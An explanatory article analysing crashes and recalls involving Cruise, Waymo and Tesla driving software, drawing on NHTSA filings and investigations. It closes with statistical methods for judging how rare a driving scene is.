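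The admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm had reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview any of the regulators.

Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, no version of Cruise's driverless software was operating on public roads.

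## Driverless cars and familiar objects in unusual arrangements

Six months before the dragging, another Cruise car drove into the back of a San Francisco city bus. Driverless cars pass buses, pickups, poles and gates every day, yet between 2022 and 2024 Cruise's and Waymo's cars hit all of these. The companies described the circumstances of the bus and pickup crashes as rare, but not those of the pole and gate crashes. The main evidence on these crashes is the recall report that a company must file with NHTSA once it decides its product has a safety defect. The company itself writes the report's descriptions of the defect, the history of the problem and the remedy.

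### The bus that hid its own front

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint. On 23 March 2023, one pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and soon after the bus began to slow.

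The software predicted that the hidden front section of the bus would keep moving forward with the traffic and that the rear section would therefore follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt.

The rear section was in plain view throughout, and an invented example shows how long the software may have had to correct itself. Both vehicles are travelling at 20 mph, 40 feet apart, when the bus starts braking at a gentle 2 m/s². If the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to about 10 feet in three seconds, but full braking at that point would still just prevent a collision. In this example, the car crashes only if the software keeps using its assumption about the hidden section for over three seconds while its sensors measure the visible section getting closer.

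Sensing, detection and classification all seem to have worked, but prediction failed. The failure may even have depended on the software's information about articulated buses, because a simpler program that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle could have based its prediction only on that section's measured speed.

A car directly behind a straight articulated bus can usually detect only the rear section, and buses often brake soon after leaving a stop, though Cruise called the circumstances rare. Cruise traced the error to its own software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The filing doesn't specify whether the new part was a hand-written rule or a retrained network. It lists one collision among 300 cars in those ten weeks, so either the error occurred only under some further condition or the cars usually had room to brake.

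### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a rider, and nobody was hurt.

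Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), explains the geometry. The pickup's rearmost axle as it travelled, which was its front axle, had its wheels turned. Wheels roll in the direction they point, so a vehicle that a truck tows this way settles at an angle to the truck equal to the steering angle $\delta$. If the axles are a distance $L$ apart, the trailing axle runs to one side of the truck's path by

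$$y = L\sin\delta.$$

If a pickup has 3.7 metres between its axles and its wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the sideways offset is about 1.3 metres, enough to put a corner in the next lane. This pickup stayed at an angle for as long as its wheels were turned, whereas an ordinary trailer swings out in a bend and then straightens.

Waymo (2024) attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led its software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. The filing doesn't give the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was facing, or that it would swing back into line behind the truck. The word "persistent" fits the second explanation slightly better. With either prediction, the software could have calculated that the lane would be clear by the time the car arrived.

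The arrangement was strange in this case, so a shortage of similar examples could explain the error. But the relative speed was low, so the car probably had time to detect that the pickup was not moving as predicted. As with the bus, the software seems to have given its prediction too much weight relative to the sensor measurements.

Both cars encountered the same pickup, so the second collision is weak evidence that such scenes are common. It is better evidence that cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until someone warns the fleet or the scene changes, whereas two human drivers might have reacted differently.

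### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving through an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger. According to The Drive, telephone poles stood at street level along the alley, inside yellow lines. The alley had no kerb or clear road edge, according to Traffic Technology Today. The car began to pull over and hit a wooden pole at 8 mph, Gizmodo reported. A car braking hard from that speed stops in less than a metre, so the Waymo didn't need to detect the pole early to avoid it.

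In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

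The filing doesn't define "damage score", but it appears to be an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs some such estimate, because it shouldn't brake hard for a drifting plastic bag. In a simple planner, the car might keep to its path whenever

$$pD < C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of contact, $D$ the damage score and $C$ the cost of stopping or going around. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.5. If the pole's score is 10, the left side is 9 and the car avoids it. If the score is 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the car drives on, although it is just as certain that the pole is there. The formula and numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a car can detect an object accurately and still hit it.

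The map should have provided a second safeguard. A hard road edge in the map limits where the car may drive, regardless of how the perception system scores the objects beyond it. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added the missing edges to the map. Either change would have prevented the crash, according to Waymo's list of conditions.

The fourth condition suggests that the fault could have stayed hidden for a long time. A rubbish bin beside the pole might have been enough to keep the car away, and the affected software dated back to March 2022. It is unclear whether the perception system gave this pole a low score because a pole inside the roadway was unfamiliar, or whether it gave all poles low scores and kerbs and map edges usually kept the cars from hitting them. Waymo could find out by replaying the recording with a kerb added in front of the pole. If the score stayed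 low, the pole's unusual position mattered only because no kerb or map edge was there to keep the car away.

### Gates and chains

A chain across a driveway has a simpler way of defeating sensors. Lidar sends out separate beams, and the distance $s$ between neighbouring beams grows with the distance $d$ from the car:

$$s \approx d\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the angle between the beams in radians. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them and return nothing. At 10 metres the gap is 3.5 centimetres, so the chain starts to return points more often, but perhaps only a few in each scan.

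Software can easily discard those few points. A clustering routine usually ignores very small groups because dust and rain also produce them, and a ground filter may remove part of a sagging chain. The posts at each end are easier to detect, but they look like the sides of an open entrance. A car travelling at 15 mph can still stop in about 2.5 metres, so detecting the chain at close range would be enough if the software acted on it.

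Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven of these collisions. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company later told the agency about nine more. The earliest of the nine happened in February 2024, within the period NHTSA's original list covered, so that list was incomplete.

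Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". The filing doesn't break down the 16 collisions by explanation, though a car whose lidar barely registers a chain needs a different repair from one that detects a gate but doesn't stop for it.

Gates are also common, and some stand where a stored map shows a drivable route. Sixteen collisions over two years suggest a recurring weakness more than an unusual event. Waymo had identified a need to improve how its cars handled such barriers before NHTSA began its investigation. It finished updating the fleet in December 2024 and said collisions were now significantly less likely. That claim was more cautious than Cruise's assurance that the bus error would not recur.

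### Floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden officer

Waymo's filings from 2026 describe failures on a larger scale. Waymo was running thousands of driverless cars in the United States and had to report defects there, so the filings aren't evidence that its cars handle strange scenes worse than its rivals' cars do.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in how the car responded, since its perception system had already detected the possible hazard.

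Slowing is often a sensible response to weak evidence, because it gives the sensors time to collect more. But lidar and cameras can't easily measure the depth of muddy water, so a car that slows and drives closer may collect little new information before it is in the flood. Unless the car has some other way to estimate the depth, it has to stop or turn back.

That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. This moved the scene outside the operational design domain but did not make the software able to handle it. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed, and NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

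Roadworks caused a longer series of failures. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered motorway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

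That "and/or" leaves open whether perception or planning failed. If the software didn't recognise the roadworks, better training on signs and cones might help. If it recognised them but ranked another hazard as worse, the error was like the one behind the pole's low damage score. Waymo's June update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, raising the priority of construction zones and making a car slow down when it might be inside one.

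The same update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, which the filing's description of the defect doesn't mention. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in May a Waymo car carrying a couple sped through a construction zone in San Francisco while police chased it. A list of repairs can therefore point to a failure that the maker's description of the defect omits.

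Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it released an update meant to reduce how often its cars encountered such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into motorway lanes closed off with cones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, also describes a car that tried to pass a rolling police roadblock by driving onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's motorway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo then stopped driving on motorways nationwide. Its second recall over closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles and still had no final remedy in late November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed lanes.

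Waymo filed another recall on the same day, 19 November, over junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a collision occurred after one of Waymo's cars followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If that is what happened in the collision, the car stopped following an instruction because it could no longer detect the person who had given it.

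The Cruise car behind the bus had made nearly the opposite mistake by relying on outdated information about something it couldn't detect. Software that tracks hidden objects needs rules for how long each piece of information stays valid. An officer's signal to stop should hold until the officer or someone else changes it, while an estimate of a hidden bus section's speed becomes unreliable within a second or two.

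### Reading the maker's own account

The filings make it possible to compare what the software had detected with what it did next, at least as the companies describe it.

| Scene | What the software had detected | What went wrong | Time from first known event to recall decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus, 2023 | Both sections, then only the rear | Predicted that the bus would keep moving | 6 days |
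| Towed pickup, 2023 | The pickup | Predicted its movement wrongly | 58 days |
| Pole, 2024 | The pole | Low damage score and a missing map edge | 15 days |
| Gates and chains, 2022 to 2024 | Unclear | Detection or response | About 29 months |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed but did not stop | 4 days |
| Motorway roadworks, spring 2026 | Unclear | Recognition, priorities or both | 58 days |

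Crash databases rarely record what the driving software detected or predicted. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces fields from a Standing General Order report about a Waymo car in Arizona. The car was changing lanes on a motorway in clear weather when it and a passenger car collided. It was inside its operational design domain, its airbags did not deploy, and it needed towing. None of these fields shows whether the software detected the other car or predicted its path correctly.

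Filings also give the dates and software versions affected, so an outsider can learn that the bus error was ten weeks old and that the pole software had been in use for two years. They include dangerous behaviour that caused no collision, such as the entries into closed lanes or, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars moving off while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. A database of collisions would miss most of these events.

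A company files a recall only if it decides, or a regulator persuades it, that a problem counts as a safety defect. Waymo discussed the pickup collisions with NHTSA on five dates before deciding to file. When its cars hit gates and chains, Waymo recalled the software involved more than four months after it had finished replacing that software, and a year after NHTSA opened its investigation. Companies may never have filed recalls for similar problems that drew less attention from the agency.

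Counting recalls probably favours failures that a company can describe as a specific fault with a specific repair. The bus crash is an example, because Cruise could identify one software release as the cause and replace it two days later. A car that is generally a little slow to respond to unusual movement has no specific fault to name, and its crashes may stay scattered through the databases with no explanation of their cause. Recall counts would therefore exaggerate the share of failures that come from clearly defined combinations of conditions. They would also make a company that files recalls readily look worse than one that doesn't.

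In its attachment to the bus filing, Cruise called the crash an "anomalous occurrence" and said it was reporting it "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo called the pickup arrangement "exceptionally rare". Neither filing includes a rate for how often such conditions occur. A company has a reason to describe the conditions narrowly, since a narrow defect makes the failure look less foreseeable and the repair more complete. The narrow description may also be accurate, but an outsider can't check it without the logs.

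NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause of the defect. The companies entered "NR", meaning "not reported", for the bus, pickup, pole and gates, and Waymo left the field blank for the flood and the spring roadworks. The companies' statements about causes are in the defect descriptions and histories. None of these six filings describes the training data, so even the most detailed one can show only that a prediction was wrong, not that a lack of examples caused the error.

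An independent account of a crash usually requires a regulator to investigate. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a single report that a Waymo car had hit a child near a school, and Claims Journal reports that the NTSB is investigating the same crash. Those agencies can compare the company's explanation with the car's records, which readers of a recall filing can't do.

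## Sun glare, fog and dust

Low sun, fog and airborne dust can hide an ordinary car from a camera. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in these conditions involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable driver-assistance system. FSD follows a route on city streets and motorways while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras, so the investigation has revived an old argument over whether cars need radar or lidar.

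### What happens to the image

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from a car ahead never reaches the camera, while other light scatters into the lens, so distant objects fade to grey. The contrast $C$ of an object at distance $d$ is roughly

$$C = C_0 e^{-3.9d/V},$$

where $C_0$ is its contrast close up and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which a person can barely make out a dark object against the sky. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 30 metres away keeps 31% of its contrast, and a car 80 metres away keeps 4%. Dust has much the same effect, but a plume can thicken within seconds, and some of it settles on the glass in front of the camera.

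Sunlight scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, adding a veil of light to the camera's image. Suppose the back of a car has a brightness of 100 and the road around it 150, so the car is a third darker. A veil of 1,000 raises them to 1,100 and 1,150, and the car is then only 4% darker. If the sensor can't register anything above 1,000, both come out identical and no software can separate them. A shorter exposure avoids this but darkens shaded surfaces, including the side of a car that faces the camera when the car is in front of a low sun.

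A detector can therefore miss a kind of car that appears thousands of times in its training data. Sometimes the image no longer contains enough information to detect the car. In other cases it does, but the network was trained on too few similar images. More training images would help only in those cases. Investigators can give the raw recording to human reviewers and to newer software, as Uber did with its Tempe data. If neither finds the car, the camera probably didn't record enough information.

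### Rimrock, Arizona, November 2023

Shortly after 5 p.m., a collision between two vehicles closed one lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock. A Toyota 4Runner stopped at the scene, and two people from it went to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then hit the 4Runner and one of the two, Johna Story, 71, who died at the scene. Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death* dates the crash to 27 November, citing state police, while NHTSA gives 28 November.

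A police spokesman said the driver was not charged because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Glare had also contributed to the first collision, which left stopped vehicles in the lane where they were hardest to detect. Driver assistance depends on a person to catch what the software misses, but here glare could impair both.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. No public log shows whether FSD detected the 4Runner.

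### Missing the car, missing the glare and warning too late

Crashes in poor visibility can involve three separate failures, which need different repairs.

| Failure | What the logs would show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the object | No detection of a vehicle in the path, or a track that ends early | Different sensors, or more training on poor images |
| The software doesn't notice that its vision is degraded | The system still rates its cameras as working normally | A better check on image quality |
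| The software warns the driver too late | The system registers poor visibility, but the alert comes just before impact | An earlier or more noticeable alert |

Degraded vision is hard to detect because a blinded camera can produce the same empty list of objects as an empty road. Software can look for washed-out pixels or lane markings that disappear unusually close to the car. Radar would provide an independent clue if it detected something the camera hadn't, but FSD doesn't use radar.

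The system has to warn the driver without waiting to detect an obstacle, because it may never detect one. At 70 mph, the alert has to come more than three seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle, and earlier still if the driver can't see the vehicle either. On a straight road towards the setting sun, glare often builds up over minutes, so a late alert is harder to excuse than in a sudden dust plume.

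A car can also slow down without waiting for the driver. If it can detect obstacles only 50 metres away and starts braking half a second later, it can stop in time from up to 58 mph with hard braking (9 m/s²) or 38 mph with gentle braking (3.5 m/s²). Version 15 of Tesla's FSD, released in November 2026, changed how the system controls speed in bad weather, according to an AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*. The article includes no measurements of the effect.

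### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in glare, fog or dust, including the one at Rimrock, and covers an estimated 2.4 million cars. In a letter that November, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA raised the possibility that drivers didn't know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. A limit written in the manual gives little protection if drivers have to judge for themselves when fog is too thick for the software.

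On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one other injury. It lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

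The agency found evidence of all three failures. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with the same problems, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla filed its report on the Rimrock crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. NHTSA has a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting, according to Electrek.

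The day after filing that report, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects degraded vision. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In 2026 NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, as it had described it in 2024, to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. As in the earlier Autopilot case, the agency is focusing on whether the system gives a supervising driver a fair chance to intervene. A remedy could meet that concern and still leave FSD unable to detect a stopped car in glare.

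### A regulator asks about training data

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reason isn't public, though carmakers sometimes soften alerts so that drivers won't learn to ignore them. In another, NHTSA asks whether 15 public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

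In the letter, NHTSA also asks how the degradation software was trained and tested, information that crash investigations seldom obtain. For two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, Tesla must state the size of the training, validation and test sets and how many examples of fog, glare and dust each contains. NHTSA also requests ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, the threshold, and the numbers of misses and false alarms.

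If the sets contain very little glare, that gap could plausibly explain why FSD failed to notice it, but if they contain a lot, the threshold or the image itself is more likely to be the cause. These figures concern only the software that judges visibility, so they can't explain why FSD missed the vehicles ahead. A separate request covers the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, which is more relevant to those misses.

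Tesla's answers may never become public. Tesla requested confidentiality for parts of its first response (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). In August 2025 it claimed confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the July 2026 requests to 23 September. The investigation was still open in early December, and no recall seems to have come from it.

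NHTSA closed a smaller case in 2026, about low-speed crashes involving Smart Summon, which moves a parked Tesla to its owner with nobody at the wheel. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that Tesla's updates reduced the number of times the software missed snow or condensation on a camera, and improved how the cars detected objects and reacted to moving gates. A blocked lens is probably easier to detect than fog, because snow on the lens stays in the same part of the image while everything else moves.

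### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla's main argument is that conflicting readings from different sensors create more risk than relying on one kind of sensor. The earlier crashes partly support this, since radar that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle causes false braking. But the complaints of unexpected braking that NHTSA began investigating in 2022 partly coincided with the switch to cameras alone, so removing radar doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

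Newsday reports that other makers of automated cars supplement cameras with radar or lidar, which Musk has dismissed as unnecessary. Critics of Tesla's choice have focused on an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for the related messages and test records. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as aimed directly at the decision to remove radar. The document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

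快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting, adds that engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. If that account is right, Musk objected partly to the radars of the time, and better ones have since become common.

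Tesla addresses glare with what it calls direct photon counting, which uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. According to NHTSA, the company said in April 2025 that this eliminated the degradation glare causes. Raw readings could recover detail that processing discards, but not detail lost to a saturated sensor. Tesla also says it has changed its cameras. TTNews reports this as a change to older vehicles, while MarketBeat reports Musk saying that the cameras changed "some months ago" and that the filings concern older vehicles. If MarketBeat's account is right, the cars under investigation may still have the old cameras.

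Radar has the clearest physical advantage in fog and dust, because its waves are millimetres long and pass the much smaller particles almost unaffected. Lidar's light has to cross the fog twice. At a visibility of 100 metres, 14% of the light remains after travelling 50 metres, but only 2% remains after the return trip. When Daimler researchers tested four lidars in a fog chamber in 2018, the sensors' range fell to about 25 metres once visibility dropped below about 40 metres. Low sun affects lidar less than it affects cameras, because lidar supplies its own light and filters out most other wavelengths.

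Direct comparisons of whole cars are scarce. In a 2025 video, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a Lexus with a Luminar lidar towards a child-sized dummy at about 40 mph. Both stopped when bright lights shone at them. In artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, only the lidar car stopped. The video shows that such a difference can occur, but Rober used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving, and a few staged runs can't establish a failure rate. The bright lights were also a poor substitute for low sun on a motorway.

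In 2021 the American Automobile Association sprayed water on the windscreens of four 2020 models to simulate moderate to heavy rain. At 35 mph, the cars hit a stationary target in a third of the runs. Such cars usually pair a camera with a radar, and the water didn't cover the radar. A second sensor evidently doesn't help much if the software won't brake unless the camera also detects the obstacle.

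Suppose that in glare the camera misses half of all stopped cars and the radar misses a tenth, independently of each other. If either sensor can trigger braking, the system misses 5%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If both must detect the stopped car, as in Tesla's early emergency braking, the system misses 55%, which is worse than the camera alone. A better rule gives radar more weight when the camera is blinded, so even a system with radar must detect when its camera's vision is degraded. The radar Tesla removed might not have saved Story either, because software of that generation often discounted stationary objects and the 4Runner had stopped.

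### Can low sun be long-tail?

The sun is low every clear morning and evening, and NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as "relatively common" in its letters. Glare is therefore not a long-tail condition in terms of frequency on the road. It could still be rare in the training data, which is why the agency's request for counts matters.

Glare together with a vehicle stopped in the lane is much rarer than glare alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a car drives 2% of its miles into strong glare and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 miles. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide once every five million miles. But glare causes collisions, as it did at Rimrock, and collisions can leave vehicles stopped in the lane. If glare made stopped vehicles five times as likely, the two would coincide once every million miles. Tesla said in April 2026 that its customers had driven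 nearly 10 billion miles on FSD, according to MarketBeat. At those rates, they would have encountered both together roughly 2,000 to 10,000 times, though an alert driver or the software would usually have avoided a crash.

The software needed to recognise that it could no longer detect obstacles far enough ahead, then slow down and warn the driver, whatever was in the lane. It didn't need to have encountered the same combination of conditions before. The person standing beside the 4Runner made the scene even rarer, but a maker could keep adding such details until the crash looked unique.

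## Estimating how rare a scene was

Waymo called the towed pickup in Phoenix "exceptionally rare" but gave no rate. To check such a claim, an investigator has to ask whether the scene is supposed to be rare per mile of driving, in the software's training data, or among crashes, because a scene can be very rare by one of these measures and common by another.

### Rare on the road, common among crashes

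Suppose that a car meets a trailer broadside across its lane once per million miles and hits it in one encounter out of a hundred. In all its other driving, the car has four equally serious crashes per hundred million miles. Let $S$ be a mile that contains the trailer and $C$ a mile that contains a crash. Bayes' rule gives the trailer's share of crashes:

$$P(S \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)} \approx \frac{10^{-2} \times 10^{-6}}{10^{-8} + 4 \times 10^{-8}} = 0.2.$$

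The trailer appears in one mile out of a million but in one crash out of five. Someone who reads only crash reports will therefore think such trailers are common, even though they are rare enough in driving logs to be easily missed.

An investigator who knows the scene's share of crashes and its exposure, meaning how often cars meet it, can use the same rule to calculate the danger of each encounter. Any error in the exposure changes the result by the same factor. If cars met the trailer only once per ten million miles and it was still involved in a fifth of crashes, they would be hitting it in one of every ten encounters.

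The formula doesn't include the trailer's share of the training data. That share probably affects $P(C \mid S)$, because a car whose network trained on more examples should hit fewer trailers, but developers can change the share without anything changing on the road.

### Counting encounters

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a category of scenario per hour of driving. The method tags driving data with activities, such as braking or changing lane, and statuses, such as "leading vehicle", then searches for the combination of tags that describes the scenario. For a cut-out, the search would look for a leading vehicle that changes lane and a stationary vehicle ahead of it.

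A search like this finds only what the tags describe. If software produced the tags and mislabeled a trailer as an overhead sign, the encounter won't be counted.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) warns against estimating the rate of each part of a scene separately and multiplying the rates, because the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour are generally not independent of the scenario. At Rimrock, for example, glare and stopped vehicles were linked.

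Carmakers who follow ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that can be dangerous even when no part breaks, have to argue that their cars are unlikely enough to meet an unknown hazardous scenario. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give the number of such scenarios or their probabilities.

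### A thousand encounters and no training example

A scene that occurs once per million miles occurs about 1,000 times in a billion fleet miles, but the training set may still contain no example of it.

Cars discard most of what they record. Suppose a fleet encounters the scene 1,000 times and uploads 1% of those encounters, and annotators label a tenth of the uploads. The expected number of labelled examples is then one, and the chance of having none is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Developers also keep some labelled clips for testing. Xu and colleagues, for example, put 2,037 of their 4,021 long-tail segments in their training set. With a similar split here, the chance of having no training example rises to about 61%.

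Uploads aren't random either. A fleet might save a clip when the driver brakes hard or when the software is uncertain. These triggers would capture a trailer that the software detected late. But if the software confidently mistook a trailer for a sign, and the trailer cleared the lane before the car arrived, neither the driver nor the software would react. The triggers could miss that clip, leaving the fleet with few examples of the error that most needs correcting.

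Developers who know about a scene can make it far more common in training than on the road by searching for it, simulating it or repeating the clips they have. So a scene's low rate per mile driven is weak evidence that the training data had too few examples of it.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an investigator searches $n$ miles of driving logs for the crash scene and finds no other instance. If the scene occurs with probability $p$ in each mile, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

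$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a search of 50 million miles found no instance of a scene, the scene could still occur as often as once every 17 million miles, or 60 times in a billion. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of miles searched. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit assumes the search would have found every instance. If it would have found only half, the limit doubles to about once every 8 million miles.

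Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a driverless fleet has to drive without a single death for

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

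Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's has passed 200 million driverless miles, but its software has changed many times during those miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the calculation assumes the system and the way it is used stay the same. A major update therefore weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

Estimates of exposure remain more reliable after a software update, because new software doesn't change how often trucks cross the road. They fail when driving patterns change, for example when a fleet that has driven only on city streets starts using motorways.

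### The chance of a kind nobody has recorded

The rule of three needs a particular scene to search for. A developer may also want to know how often its cars will meet kinds of scene that are missing from its records altogether. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a collection holds $n$ observations and $f_1$ kinds appear in it only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

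$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose a scene picked at random from the collection had arrived last. It would have been the first of its kind only if the collection contains no other scene of that kind, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ scenes.

Suppose reviewers have sorted 10,000 unusual scenes into 400 kinds and have seen 150 of those kinds only once. The chance that the next unusual scene is of a new kind is then about 150 out of 10,000, or 1.5%. If the fleet encounters 2,000 unusual scenes a week, about 30 of them will be of kinds not yet in the collection.

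One example is hardly enough to train on, so it is also useful to estimate the chance that the next scene belongs to a kind seen exactly once. By the same method, this chance is about $2f_2/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. If $f_2$ is 60, that adds another 1.2%.

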